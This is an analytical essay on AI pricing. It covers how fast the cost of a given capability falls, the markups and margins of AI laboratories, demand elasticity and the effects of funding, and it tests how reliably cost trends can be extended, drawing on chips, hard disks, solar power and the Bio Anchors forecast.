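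People who only want to use a model should catch up faster. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, a fixed budget pays to run a model ten times as large, which would take about 100 times as much computing to train. But Gundlach and colleagues assumed that inference gets nine times cheaper each year. Catching up would take much longer at the rate Zhu found for list prices.

Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in what they can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a reply co-written by all three researchers who made the original argument, shows that whether cheap and expensive models converge depends on the measure of performance. They always converge in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does. If it has none, the gap persists or grows unless the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm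 of computing.

The length of task a model can complete has no such limit. If a task consists of independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, then

**steps completed with a 50% chance of success ≈ 0.69 / ε**

Suppose a cheap model fails on 1% of steps and the best model on 0.1%. With a 50% chance of success, they can complete tasks of about 69 and 690 steps. If the failure rates later fall to 0.2% and 0.01%, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.19, but the task lengths rise to about 350 and 6,900 steps, so the gap between them grows about tenfold. A buyer who checks each step will soon find the cheap model good enough, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will not.

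Fogelson and colleagues connect this to the scaling law by arguing that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computing. With computing growing 4.1x and algorithms improving 2.7x a year, error rates would halve, and agents' time horizons double, only about every two years. But since 2024, horizons have doubled roughly every three months. Reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out, is a likely reason. Gundlach and colleagues had doubted that their argument would hold for models trained on their own output. The distinction between limited and unlimited measures still holds, but the loss formula is a poor basis for predicting when agents will stop improving.

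Even where cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones, the gap can widen for years first. In chess, the gap can close for one use and remain for another. A budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so more computing adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. It can still be worth paying for in a match between programs, where the opponent may be stronger.

### New capabilities and cheaper old ones

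A shortage of text would mainly delay new capabilities. Making an existing capability cheaper requires far less new data, because developers can distil a model that already has it. Chips and serving methods also improve regardless of how much text exists.

A smaller model can match a larger one if it is trained on more text. By the original formula, a model with Chinchilla's loss could be 15 times smaller if its developer trained it on 300 trillion tokens, and 24 times smaller with unlimited text. The re-estimated constants give about 5 and 7 times. At that level of performance, the existing stock of text is enough for most of the possible reduction in size. But if a model already needed the whole stock, its developer would have to use distillation or better methods to make it smaller.

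Prices have fallen fastest for capabilities that models reached recently. If a lack of data held back the best models, existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper for several years, but there would be fewer new capabilities with fast-falling prices. A price index that covers many levels of performance would therefore begin to fall more slowly some time after progress at the frontier slowed.

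## Competition, profit margins and outside funding

A price can also fall when the seller's costs don't. Competition can push the markup, the ratio of price to running cost, down towards 1, and investors can hold it below 1 for as long as they are willing to cover the loss. In price data, such a fall looks the same as one caused by better chips or algorithms, but it stops when the margin or the investors' money runs out.

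### How long a markup lasts

The premium on a new capability shrinks as rivals catch up, and shrinks most once open-weight models match that capability, because the many companies hosting them can undercut one another. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked list prices for 90 days up to 19 November 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones, each of which has a single seller.

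According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. A laboratory therefore has about four months before other companies can sell the same measured performance at close to the running cost. If a new model brings in $500 million a month more than it costs to run, it earns $2 billion in that time, which has to pay for its training and the research behind it. After that, the laboratory must cut the price or offer something better.

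In practice, the price gap between closed and open-weight models has lasted much longer than four months. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models list at a median of 5.6 times the price of open-weight ones, and that this gap has not measurably changed since 2023. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites survey figures in which open-weight models account for 19% of the tokens large companies use but only 4% of their spending. By those figures, closed models also cost 5.6 times as much per token.

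Neither comparison matches models by capability, so some of the gap probably reflects higher running costs. Buyers may also have good reasons to pay more. Heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar work, so the four-month lag may understate how far open-weight models trail in practice. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) found that large companies buying through cloud services moved towards expensive models in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that they cared more about reliability and trust in the supplier than about price.

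The high markup on any one capability may not last long, but a laboratory that keeps releasing better models always has something to sell at a high markup. This would explain how the price of a fixed capability can fall quickly without the company's overall margin falling.

### What the companies earn

Anthropic's margin rose while AI was getting cheaper. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* puts it at −94% in 2024 and about 40% in 2025. If these are gross margins, which compare revenue with the cost of serving customers, Anthropic's revenue covered about half of that cost in 2024 and was about 1.7 times that cost in 2025. Its serving costs must then have fallen much faster than its prices, unless customers moved to more profitable products. Either way, a shrinking margin can't explain any fall in Anthropic's prices over that period.

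Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares, gives more detail. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, but $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so the loss is a poor guide to whether Anthropic's prices cover its costs.

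The chip shortage then cut into these earnings. According to Sacra, revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. These ratios include the computing used for training and research, so they understate the markup on running a model. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, which implies a markup of 1/(1 − 0.44), or about 1.8.

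OpenAI lost far more on its operations. According to leaked accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, or $2.60 in costs for every dollar earned. Those costs include research and training, so OpenAI may still have sold its tokens for more than they cost to produce. Axios reports a projection that the company would burn $14 billion in cash in 2026, up from $8–9 billion in 2025.

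It is much less clear whether the cheapest Chinese models make money, although they matter a great deal to average prices. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that two DeepSeek models were the most used on OpenRouter for five weeks in a row up to 22 November. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) counts 129 price cuts and 123 increases that month, and half of all changes took a model back to a price it had had within the previous 30 days. Hosts of open-weight models would probably have kept cutting prices if they had large margins, so their margins may be small. But a host doesn't pay to train the model, so a price that is profitable for the host could still leave the developer with a loss.

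### Subscriptions

Many customers pay a fixed monthly fee instead of a price per token. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that the use included in a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at list prices. If OpenAI's list prices are also 1.8 times its costs, serving a subscriber who uses the full allowance costs about $7,800 a month, as much as 39 subscribers pay. The plan can still be profitable if most subscribers use very little.

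Axios reports that 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal subscription plans. A developer can raise the real price of a subscription by tightening its usage limits, without changing the fee or any list price. Indexes based on token prices would not reflect such an increase.

### How long a shrinking margin can keep prices falling

If prices fall faster than running costs, the markup shrinks until it reaches 1:

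**years until price meets cost = ln(markup) / ln(annual factor for price / annual factor for cost)**

If a company charges 1.8 times its costs, and prices fall 5x a year while costs fall 3x, its profit margin reaches zero after ln 1.8 / ln(5/3) years, or about 14 months. After that, prices can fall only 3x a year unless the company sells at a loss. The table shows how long prices could keep falling 5x a year in other cases.

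| Starting point | Costs fall 3x a year | Costs stop falling |
|---|---|---|
| Markup of 1.8 | 14 months | 4 months |
| Markup of 1.8, after which investors cover up to half the cost | 30 months | 10 months |
| Markup of 5.6 | 40 months | 13 months |

The last row counts the entire price gap between closed and open-weight models as markup, which almost certainly overstates margins. Even so, shrinking margins could replace progress in chips and algorithms for only about a year. Eliminating a 1.8x markup over ten years would make prices fall only 1.06x faster per year.

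Competition matters little to a forecast for the next decade, though a forecast for next year has to allow for it. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a competition factor of 2.5x a year for AIME. At that rate, a price 1.8 times cost would fall to cost in less than eight months. If the factor measures shrinking markups and not technical progress, it can't continue for long.

### Token prices and chip rents in 2026

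Phillips attributes the 2026 fall in token prices to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Chip rents rose over the same period, and Phillips concludes that the cost of providing AI exceeds what customers pay for it by a growing amount.

The comparison uses data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, and Silicon Data. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) gives some of the numbers. Between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, token use among the companies Ramp tracks grew 85x and their spending grew 29x, so the average price per token fell by about two thirds. Neocloud rents rose 48% in a year, according to Silicon Data.

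Most of the fall in token prices in 2026 came after the spring. YipitData, which combines cloud and OpenRouter data, found that the average price paid fell 39% in the second half of 2025 but only 6% from January to May 2026. On OpenRouter, the average price had fallen about 15% by the end of March. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports an 83% fall between early January and mid-November, which implies that the price fell by about 80% after March.

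The largest changes are for November alone, when token use rose 79% from October, the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). These figures are consistent, since 1.79 × 0.61 is about 1.09. But EconoTimes doesn't name their source, and it published them on 26 November, before the month ended. OpenRouter's data for the four weeks to mid-November show a similar pattern but smaller changes. Token use rose 39% and spending stayed flat, so the average price fell about 28%.

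An average price can fall this fast without any seller cutting prices. Suppose customers buy 50 million tokens from a model priced at $10 per million and 50 million from one priced at $0.50 per million. They spend $525, an average of $5.25 per million tokens. The next month, at the same prices, they buy the same amount from each model plus another 79 million tokens from the cheaper one. Token use rises 79%, spending rises 7.5% to $564.50, and the average price falls 40%. These changes almost exactly match the November figures.

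A shift in usage toward cheaper models probably accounts for much of the decline in the average price. In November, 83% of the 374 paid models on OpenRouter kept the same price all month, while EconoTimes reports higher use of two cheap models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Caching also lowers the average price without a price cut, as YipitData points out. However, a count of price changes to existing models misses cuts that arrive with a new model, such as the November flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both priced 20% below the previous versions. It also gives a cut on a popular model no more weight than one on a model that few people use.

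All this weakens Phillips's conclusion that AI companies are losing more and more on what they sell. When customers switch to a smaller model, the provider earns less per token but also needs less computing to produce each one. Higher rents squeezed Anthropic's margins in the third quarter, but its revenue was still well above its spending on computing. The average token price also fell much faster than price cuts alone could have lowered the price of a fixed capability, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

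### Does cheaper AI raise total spending?

In the 19th century the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal led to more coal being burned. Optimists about AI investment often apply this Jevons paradox to tokens, and argue that falling prices will bring in more revenue because customers will use so much more. Whether they are right depends on the price elasticity of demand:

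**elasticity = ln(growth in use) / ln(fall in price)**

If the price falls tenfold and use grows tenfold, the elasticity is 1 and spending stays the same. Spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. This seemed to support the optimists, and Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called it the "Jevons paradox in action". But on OpenRouter, the measured elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth (up to 16 November). *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes spending there as flatlining. Ramp's lead economist told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of the work.

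These ratios are unreliable measures of how customers respond to price. Use also grows because models improve and new customers arrive, but the formula counts all of that growth as a response to lower prices. The elasticity of 5.5 almost certainly includes a lot of growth from these other causes. Errors in the price change also distort the ratios. Tunguz calculates an elasticity of 4.3 from Ramp's data, using a price fall of 43%, but in the same data token use grew 11.1x and spending 4.7x, which implies a price fall of 58% and an elasticity of 2.8.

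A temporary discount is a better test, because fewer other things change in a few weeks. OpenAI cut the prices of two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026, but not the price of the larger Sol. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6x for Terra and 13.8x for Luna, but only 1.1x for Sol. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* puts Luna's price cut at 80%, which means customers spent about 2.8 times as much on Luna as before. But most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other laboratories, so total spending on AI rose by much less. A price war can benefit the company that starts it while reducing the industry's revenue.

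Dubach cites estimates from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure data that put the short-run elasticity of demand "just above one", and explains them with the example of a bank that has approved $2 million for AI contract review when the supplier cuts its price tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts, but the manager in charge has no argument for a bigger budget, so spending stays at $2 million. The response could be larger over several years. Dubach concedes that developers may build agents that call a model hundreds of times per task when tokens are nearly free.

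Anthropic's revenue, which grew almost 14x in a year, is the best evidence on the other side. Much of that revenue comes through direct contracts and cloud marketplaces, which OpenRouter and Ramp data largely exclude. Tunguz notes that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 made each task cheaper in November 2025. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so the faster growth is weak evidence about the effect of price alone.

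Cheaper tokens alone seem to bring in little extra revenue, at least within a year or so. Spending has grown mainly because models became more capable. If that progress slowed, price cuts probably wouldn't generate enough revenue to keep investment in chips growing at its present rate, and the industry would depend even more on outside funding.

### If funding tightens

Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Phillips describes a sharp sell-off in AI shares, driven by doubts about when the industry would turn its investment into profit. Nvidia's shares fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, according to EconoTimes, although the resignation of its chief executive also unsettled investors. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system.

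Tighter funding would first affect companies that sell at a loss. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told Axios that the large laboratories will have to raise prices once they are public companies. OpenAI would have needed prices 2.6 times as high to cover all of its 2025 costs from the same sales volume. If prices fall 5x a year, an increase of that size would undo about seven months of decline. Customers seem unlikely to accept it while rivals and open-weight models are available, so a laboratory short of money would be more likely to cut research and training.

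If several laboratories failed or merged, the survivors could keep high markups for longer. This would make little difference for capabilities that open-weight models already have, because anyone with a copy can keep hosting those models. It would matter more for newer capabilities, because the four-month lag before open-weight models match them would grow if funding to train new open-weight models ran out.

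Chips would probably get cheaper to rent if their owners went bankrupt. An owner needs about $2.00 an hour to recover the purchase price of an Nvidia GB300 system over four years. A buyer who gets the system out of bankruptcy for a quarter of that price needs only $0.50. Creditors who can't find a buyer may accept even less, since electricity for an H100, including its server and cooling, costs only about 14 cents an hour. Rents have fallen this sharply before, when H100 rents dropped by about three quarters from their earlier peak.

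Long-term contracts could push prices down further. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them by value. It must therefore pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, which is more than six times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If demand fell short, Anthropic would do better to sell that capacity cheaply than to leave it idle.

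A funding crisis could make existing capabilities cheaper for a few years while delaying new ones. The lower prices would be temporary, because cheap second-hand chips reduce orders for new ones. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, almost four times as much as two years earlier, according to Dubach. Chip and memory makers plan their factories around that spending, so a sharp cut could slow the hardware trend long after the surplus of used chips was gone.

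## How reliably cost trends can be extended

Forecasters usually extend AI prices as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which assumes that changes in chips, algorithms and profit margins will together keep lowering prices at the same rate. Researchers have tested this kind of forecast on dozens of other technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, many with much longer records than AI.

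### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised form of Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright derived from aircraft production in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles.

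**Moore's law: cost = initial cost × e^(−μ × years)**

**Wright's law: cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−ω)**

Under Wright's law, costs fall because companies build more and learn from it. With ω = 0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. A collapse in investment would therefore slow the decline, whereas under Moore's law costs would keep falling whatever companies did.

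Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for forecasting technology costs on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. For each past year, they fitted the rules to the data up to that point and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based only on the current year's output did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as scale. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

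The two laws forecast almost equally well because output usually grows exponentially while costs fall. If cumulative output grows 40% a year and ω is 0.32, cost under Wright's law falls 10% every year, the same constant rate of decline as in Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed that when growth is steady, the two laws also have identical expected errors. Wright's law can do clearly better only if output grows fast in some years and slowly in others, because only then do the data show how cost responds to output, and few technologies have such a record. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since customers buy more when prices fall.

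Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts for AI chips if production slowed. Suppose cumulative output grows 2.6x a year, as the world's AI computing capacity did in the year to November 2026, and the cost of an operation falls 1.49x a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025. Then ω is about 0.42, meaning cost falls 25% with each doubling of cumulative output. If output then grew only 1.7x a year, roughly what the IEA's power projection allows, cost would fall 1.25x a year under Wright's law. After five years an operation would be 3 times cheaper, compared with 7.3 times under Moore's law. These numbers are only illustrative, because the initial output and cost rates cover different periods.

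The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters less for solar power. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast a global average of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law. They forecast $12 to $15 under Wright's law, with construction slowing as the market matures. They consider it an open question which rule is better.

### How fast the errors grow

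Nagy and colleagues ranked the rules, but a forecaster also needs to know how wrong a given forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

**log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + shock**

Here μ is the average yearly fall, and the shocks are random with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so a shortage that makes a product 30% more expensive also raises the forecast for every later year by 30%. A straight line fitted through all the data would instead imply that the price soon returns to the line.

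To forecast t years ahead, they start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly fall over the previous m years. New shocks keep accumulating, which adds K² to the variance of the error each year, or K²t in total. The estimate of μ is also wrong by some amount, with a variance of K²/m. That mistake repeats every year of the forecast, so it contributes K²t²/m. Together,

**error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)**

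The table gives the value of t + t²/m. The width of the error band grows with its square root.

| Forecast | From 3 years of data | From 10 years | From 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years ahead | 13.3 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 years ahead | 43.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |

Most price series for AI cover about three years or less. A five-year forecast based on three years of data has an error band about 1.5 times as wide as one based on thirty years, and is as uncertain as a ten-year forecast based on thirty years. The short record hardly affects a forecast of next year's price. When a forecast covers more years than the record does, error in the estimated trend exceeds the error from year-to-year price fluctuations.

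Collecting more prices from the same few years doesn't solve this. In a random walk, the best estimate of the average yearly fall depends only on the first and last cost, so improving it requires a longer record. The 138 prices that Gundlach and colleagues collected for GPQA-Diamond show fairly well how fast prices fell over 19 months, but give little evidence of whether those months were typical.

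Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent. Good and bad years each tended to come in runs. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 years, the longest that enough of the series allowed them to test. Beyond 11 years ahead, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast, though few series were long enough to check this.

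### What this means for AI prices

The factor of 1.5 applies only if the forecaster knows K, and three yearly changes give only a very rough estimate of it. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails when data are scarce. With this distribution and the same estimate of K, the 95% band for a five-year forecast is about 3.2 times as wide with three years of data as with thirty.

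Data on other technologies can help estimate K, the size of the yearly shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. For chips whose price-performance improves 1.49x a year, that gives an estimated K of 0.32. The central forecast after five years is a 7.3x improvement. The range within one standard deviation of that forecast is 2.3x to 24x with three years of data, and 3.4x to 16x with thirty.

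Because the record is short, the same calculation gives a very wide range of forecasts for the price of a fixed level of AI capability. If the price falls 5x a year, the central forecast is a 3,125x fall over five years, with a range from 33x to about 290,000x. This extends the relationship well beyond the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3x a year. The true range could be much narrower if AI progress is steadier than that comparison suggests, but the record is too short to tell.

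### What the formula leaves out

The random walk has no floor, so it would extend a trend past any physical limit unless the limit had already begun to slow progress. A trend fitted to total cost can also miss a floor set by one component, as it would for onshore wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbines have become 4% cheaper a year since 1980, while installation and other site costs haven't fallen over almost three decades. They suspect that larger turbines are harder to install, and that this cancels out the savings from builders' experience. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, it should approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar panels and their installation costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so projecting the two separately gives solar no floor.

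The formula only partly accounts for sudden changes in a trend. Several of the 53 technologies had such changes, so they contribute to the measured errors. But the formula treats each change as one more shock, and it doesn't distinguish a technology close to a limit from one that could keep improving for decades.

The sample is also biased towards technologies that became cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear age couldn't have known to leave it out. Even experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. AI has already become cheaper, so it belongs among the improving technologies so far, but the selection used each technology's whole record, and AI's record is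 still very short.

Progress can also come in sudden steps that look like a steady trend in a short record. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked the best specifications on sale among 1.74 million electronic components. They defined an advance as an improvement of at least 26% between successive observations. In 29 capabilities they examined closely, 78% of bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first step supplied 79% of the improvement on average. That share overstates how uneven progress is in general, because the windows were chosen to begin with an advance. Still, Epoch AI's chip series for 2023 to 2025 shows a similar pattern, since most of its gain came with the move to Blackwell. Data on competition and the range of products on sale didn't help M'Hamdi and Jeong predict the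 next step.

### Clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it completes each second. It rose for decades because smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. The reason is Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

**capacitance × voltage² × clock speed**

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their former values, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half the power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48) and takes up about half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

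This worked only while voltage kept falling. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leak grows steeply as designers lower the voltage at which the transistors switch. If voltage stays fixed and clock speeds keep rising as before, a transistor of half the area uses as much power as the larger one did, so each shrink doubles the heat per square millimetre.

The chip industry's roadmap, a shared 15-year projection, looked accurate until just before the trend in processor clock speeds broke. The 1999 edition projected 2.1 GHz in 2001, 3.5 GHz in 2004 and 4.15 GHz in 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, slightly ahead of schedule. Extending the old trend would have given about 10 GHz by 2010. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*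 points out that ten years after Intel's release, standard processors had not even doubled its speed.

Engineers had seen the heat problem coming. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, showed a conference a chart on which the heat density of processors was climbing towards that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle. Yet the roadmap added total heat to its reasons for slower clocks only in 2007, when it cut the expected growth in clock speed from 17% a year to 8%. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) acknowledges that companies often treated its numbers as targets to beat. This may explain the delay, since a target can stay in place after people have stopped believing it as a forecast.

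### Predictions of the end that came too soon

The chip industry repeatedly underestimated how fast transistors would shrink. Its 1994 roadmap assumed a new generation every three years, but companies delivered one every two. The 2001 edition again assumed three years and forecast the 22 nm generation for 2016, but Intel began selling 22 nm processors in April 2012. Part of that four-year gap comes from naming, since the roadmap's figure referred to the spacing of wires in memory chips. Dennard later remarked that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost, and that Texas Instruments had given up far too early.

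Some optimists were right about transistor costs but wrong about clock speeds. A 1990s roadmap paper, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), identified no major physical limits to cheaper chips for 15 to 20 years. Transistors kept getting cheaper until about 2012, but clock speeds stalled long before then. Earlier forecasts of clock speed had been too low. In 1989 Intel projected that its processors would exceed 250 MHz in 2000, but in 2000 it sold one that ran at 1.5 GHz.

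After clock speeds stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors for more cores. More cores help only programs that can split their work into parallel parts. Language models can, so AI chips kept improving quickly while ordinary software gained much less. Whether the trend ended around 2005 depends on the software being run.

### Hard disks

The cost of storing a gigabyte on a hard disk fell 30% to 40% a year until 2010, a pattern engineers call Kryder's law. The storage specialist David Rosenthal recalled that "almost everyone believed that long-term storage was effectively free" (The Register, 2014). If they were right, anyone who could pay to keep data for a few years could keep it forever.

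In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make hard disks, and prices jumped and did not return to their earlier trend. By 2014, storage cost more than seven times what it would have if the trend had continued from 2010. Given the size of the shocks Farmer and Lafond found in their hard disk data, an error that large would be nearly three standard deviations from a four-year forecast. Allowing for correlation between successive shocks reduces this to about two standard deviations, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

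*Storage Media Update* (2020), a post on Rosenthal's blog, divides the record into a rapid fall, a flat period after the floods and a much slower fall. In spring 2013 the cheapest 3-terabyte drives cost about 4.3 cents per gigabyte. The blog post *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* reports prices of 1.9 cents in mid-2019 and no real decline over the next year and a half. The fall between 2013 and 2019 works out at about 12% a year. Even a 30% annual fall would have brought the price below half a cent by mid-2019.

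The slowdown had started in 2010, before the floods that got much of the blame. Manufacturers were struggling to replace their recording method with one that heats the disk as it writes, and they kept postponing the new drives. A 2009 projection was that a single platter, one of the several disks inside a drive, would hold 20 terabytes by 2020. In December 2020 the largest drive in the blog post's price survey held 18 terabytes in total and cost about $645. Small drives had also reached a price floor of about $40, whether they held 250 gigabytes or a terabyte, because the casing, motor and other fixed parts made up most of the cost.

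### Solar panels

Expecting solar panel prices to stop falling was a serious mistake. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a roughly 2,330-fold fall. They forecast a further decline of roughly 10% a year and gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2023 the price was about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, a fifth below their central forecast after adjusting for inflation.

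Official scenarios did worse. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 of the models that the UN's climate panel uses. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had higher costs than their median forecast, and several showed less solar capacity in 2040 than already exists. Much of the gap came from outdated starting prices, and correcting for them brought most of the scenarios into good agreement with the trend forecast. A modeller can estimate the rate of progress reasonably well and still be far off because the starting prices are out of date. AI prices are falling several-fold a year, so the same mistake would cause a much larger error.

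Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, judge that even the most aggressive IPCC and IEA scenarios are too pessimistic about how much solar power will be built. Their own 90% interval for solar generation in 2050 is very wide, from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year. Most of this criticism comes from the Oxford group that developed the trend methods, and its members have also been too optimistic. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that simple extrapolation would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which is now clearly out of reach. Solar's cost trend has held up much better than its growth trend.

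### Which warnings apply to AI

Progress in clock speeds and disks showed similar warning signs before it slowed. In each case it relied on one mechanism, engineers could name what would stop that mechanism, and the replacement was late or missing. AI chips show some of these signs, since transistors no longer get cheaper and number formats have little room left to shrink. Designers have other ways to improve AI chips, which they lacked for clock speed, but several of these give only a one-time gain.

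AI hardware also shows the warning sign seen in wind power, uneven progress between components. Nvidia's 16-bit arithmetic per dollar has improved 41% a year, but its memory bandwidth per dollar has improved only 8%. If each accounts for half the cost of running a model and these rates continue, after ten years the arithmetic would be 31 times cheaper but the total only 4 times cheaper, and nearly all of the remaining cost would be memory. Providers can avoid part of this by reading less memory per token, so the example is more useful for identifying the bottleneck than for forecasting prices.

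Algorithmic progress has no known physical limit comparable to those on hardware. But many past algorithmic gains needed ever larger training runs, so algorithmic progress could slow along with hardware progress instead of making up for it.

A pause in falling prices is, on its own, weak evidence of whether the trend has ended. Solar costs rose in the years before 2010 because materials became scarce. Nagy and colleagues reported that industry experts expected the rise to be brief, and it was. Disk makers could have made a similar prediction after the floods damaged their factories, but it would have been wrong, because the decline in disk prices had already begun to slow for a technical reason that repairing the factories didn't remove.

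The chip and memory shortage of 2026 could hide a slowdown in the same way. The evidence is mixed, since Zhu's index of list prices stopped falling in the first half of the year but the price per completed task kept dropping. While chips are scarce, rents can't show whether the underlying trend has slowed. Production costs per operation and the computing needed per task are better evidence because a shortage affects them less. If both keep falling, prices should resume their decline once supply catches up. If they have stalled, new factories will lower rents but won't restore the old trend.

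## How forecasts of AI computing and costs turned out

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making thousands of forecasts from old data. Few people published forecasts of AI computing in advance, but forecasts made in advance also test the forecaster's judgement in choosing a trend. Several from 2018 to 2025 are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to speed up economic growth dramatically. Nobody knew how many operations the training would take, so Cotra averaged several guesses taken from biology, such as the computing done by a human brain. Cotra then projected three quantities until their product was large enough:

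**operations per dollar × dollars spent on one training run × gain from better algorithms = operations needed with 2020 algorithms**

Cotra gave a median date of 2050, and moved it to 2040 in 2022.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's forecast with growth rates that Epoch AI has since measured. Spending and operations per dollar grew at close to the expected rates. Algorithms improved by about 200% a year, compared with the 30% or so that Cotra had assumed. The forecast implied that all the factors together would grow 3.6x a year, but they grew 10.7x.

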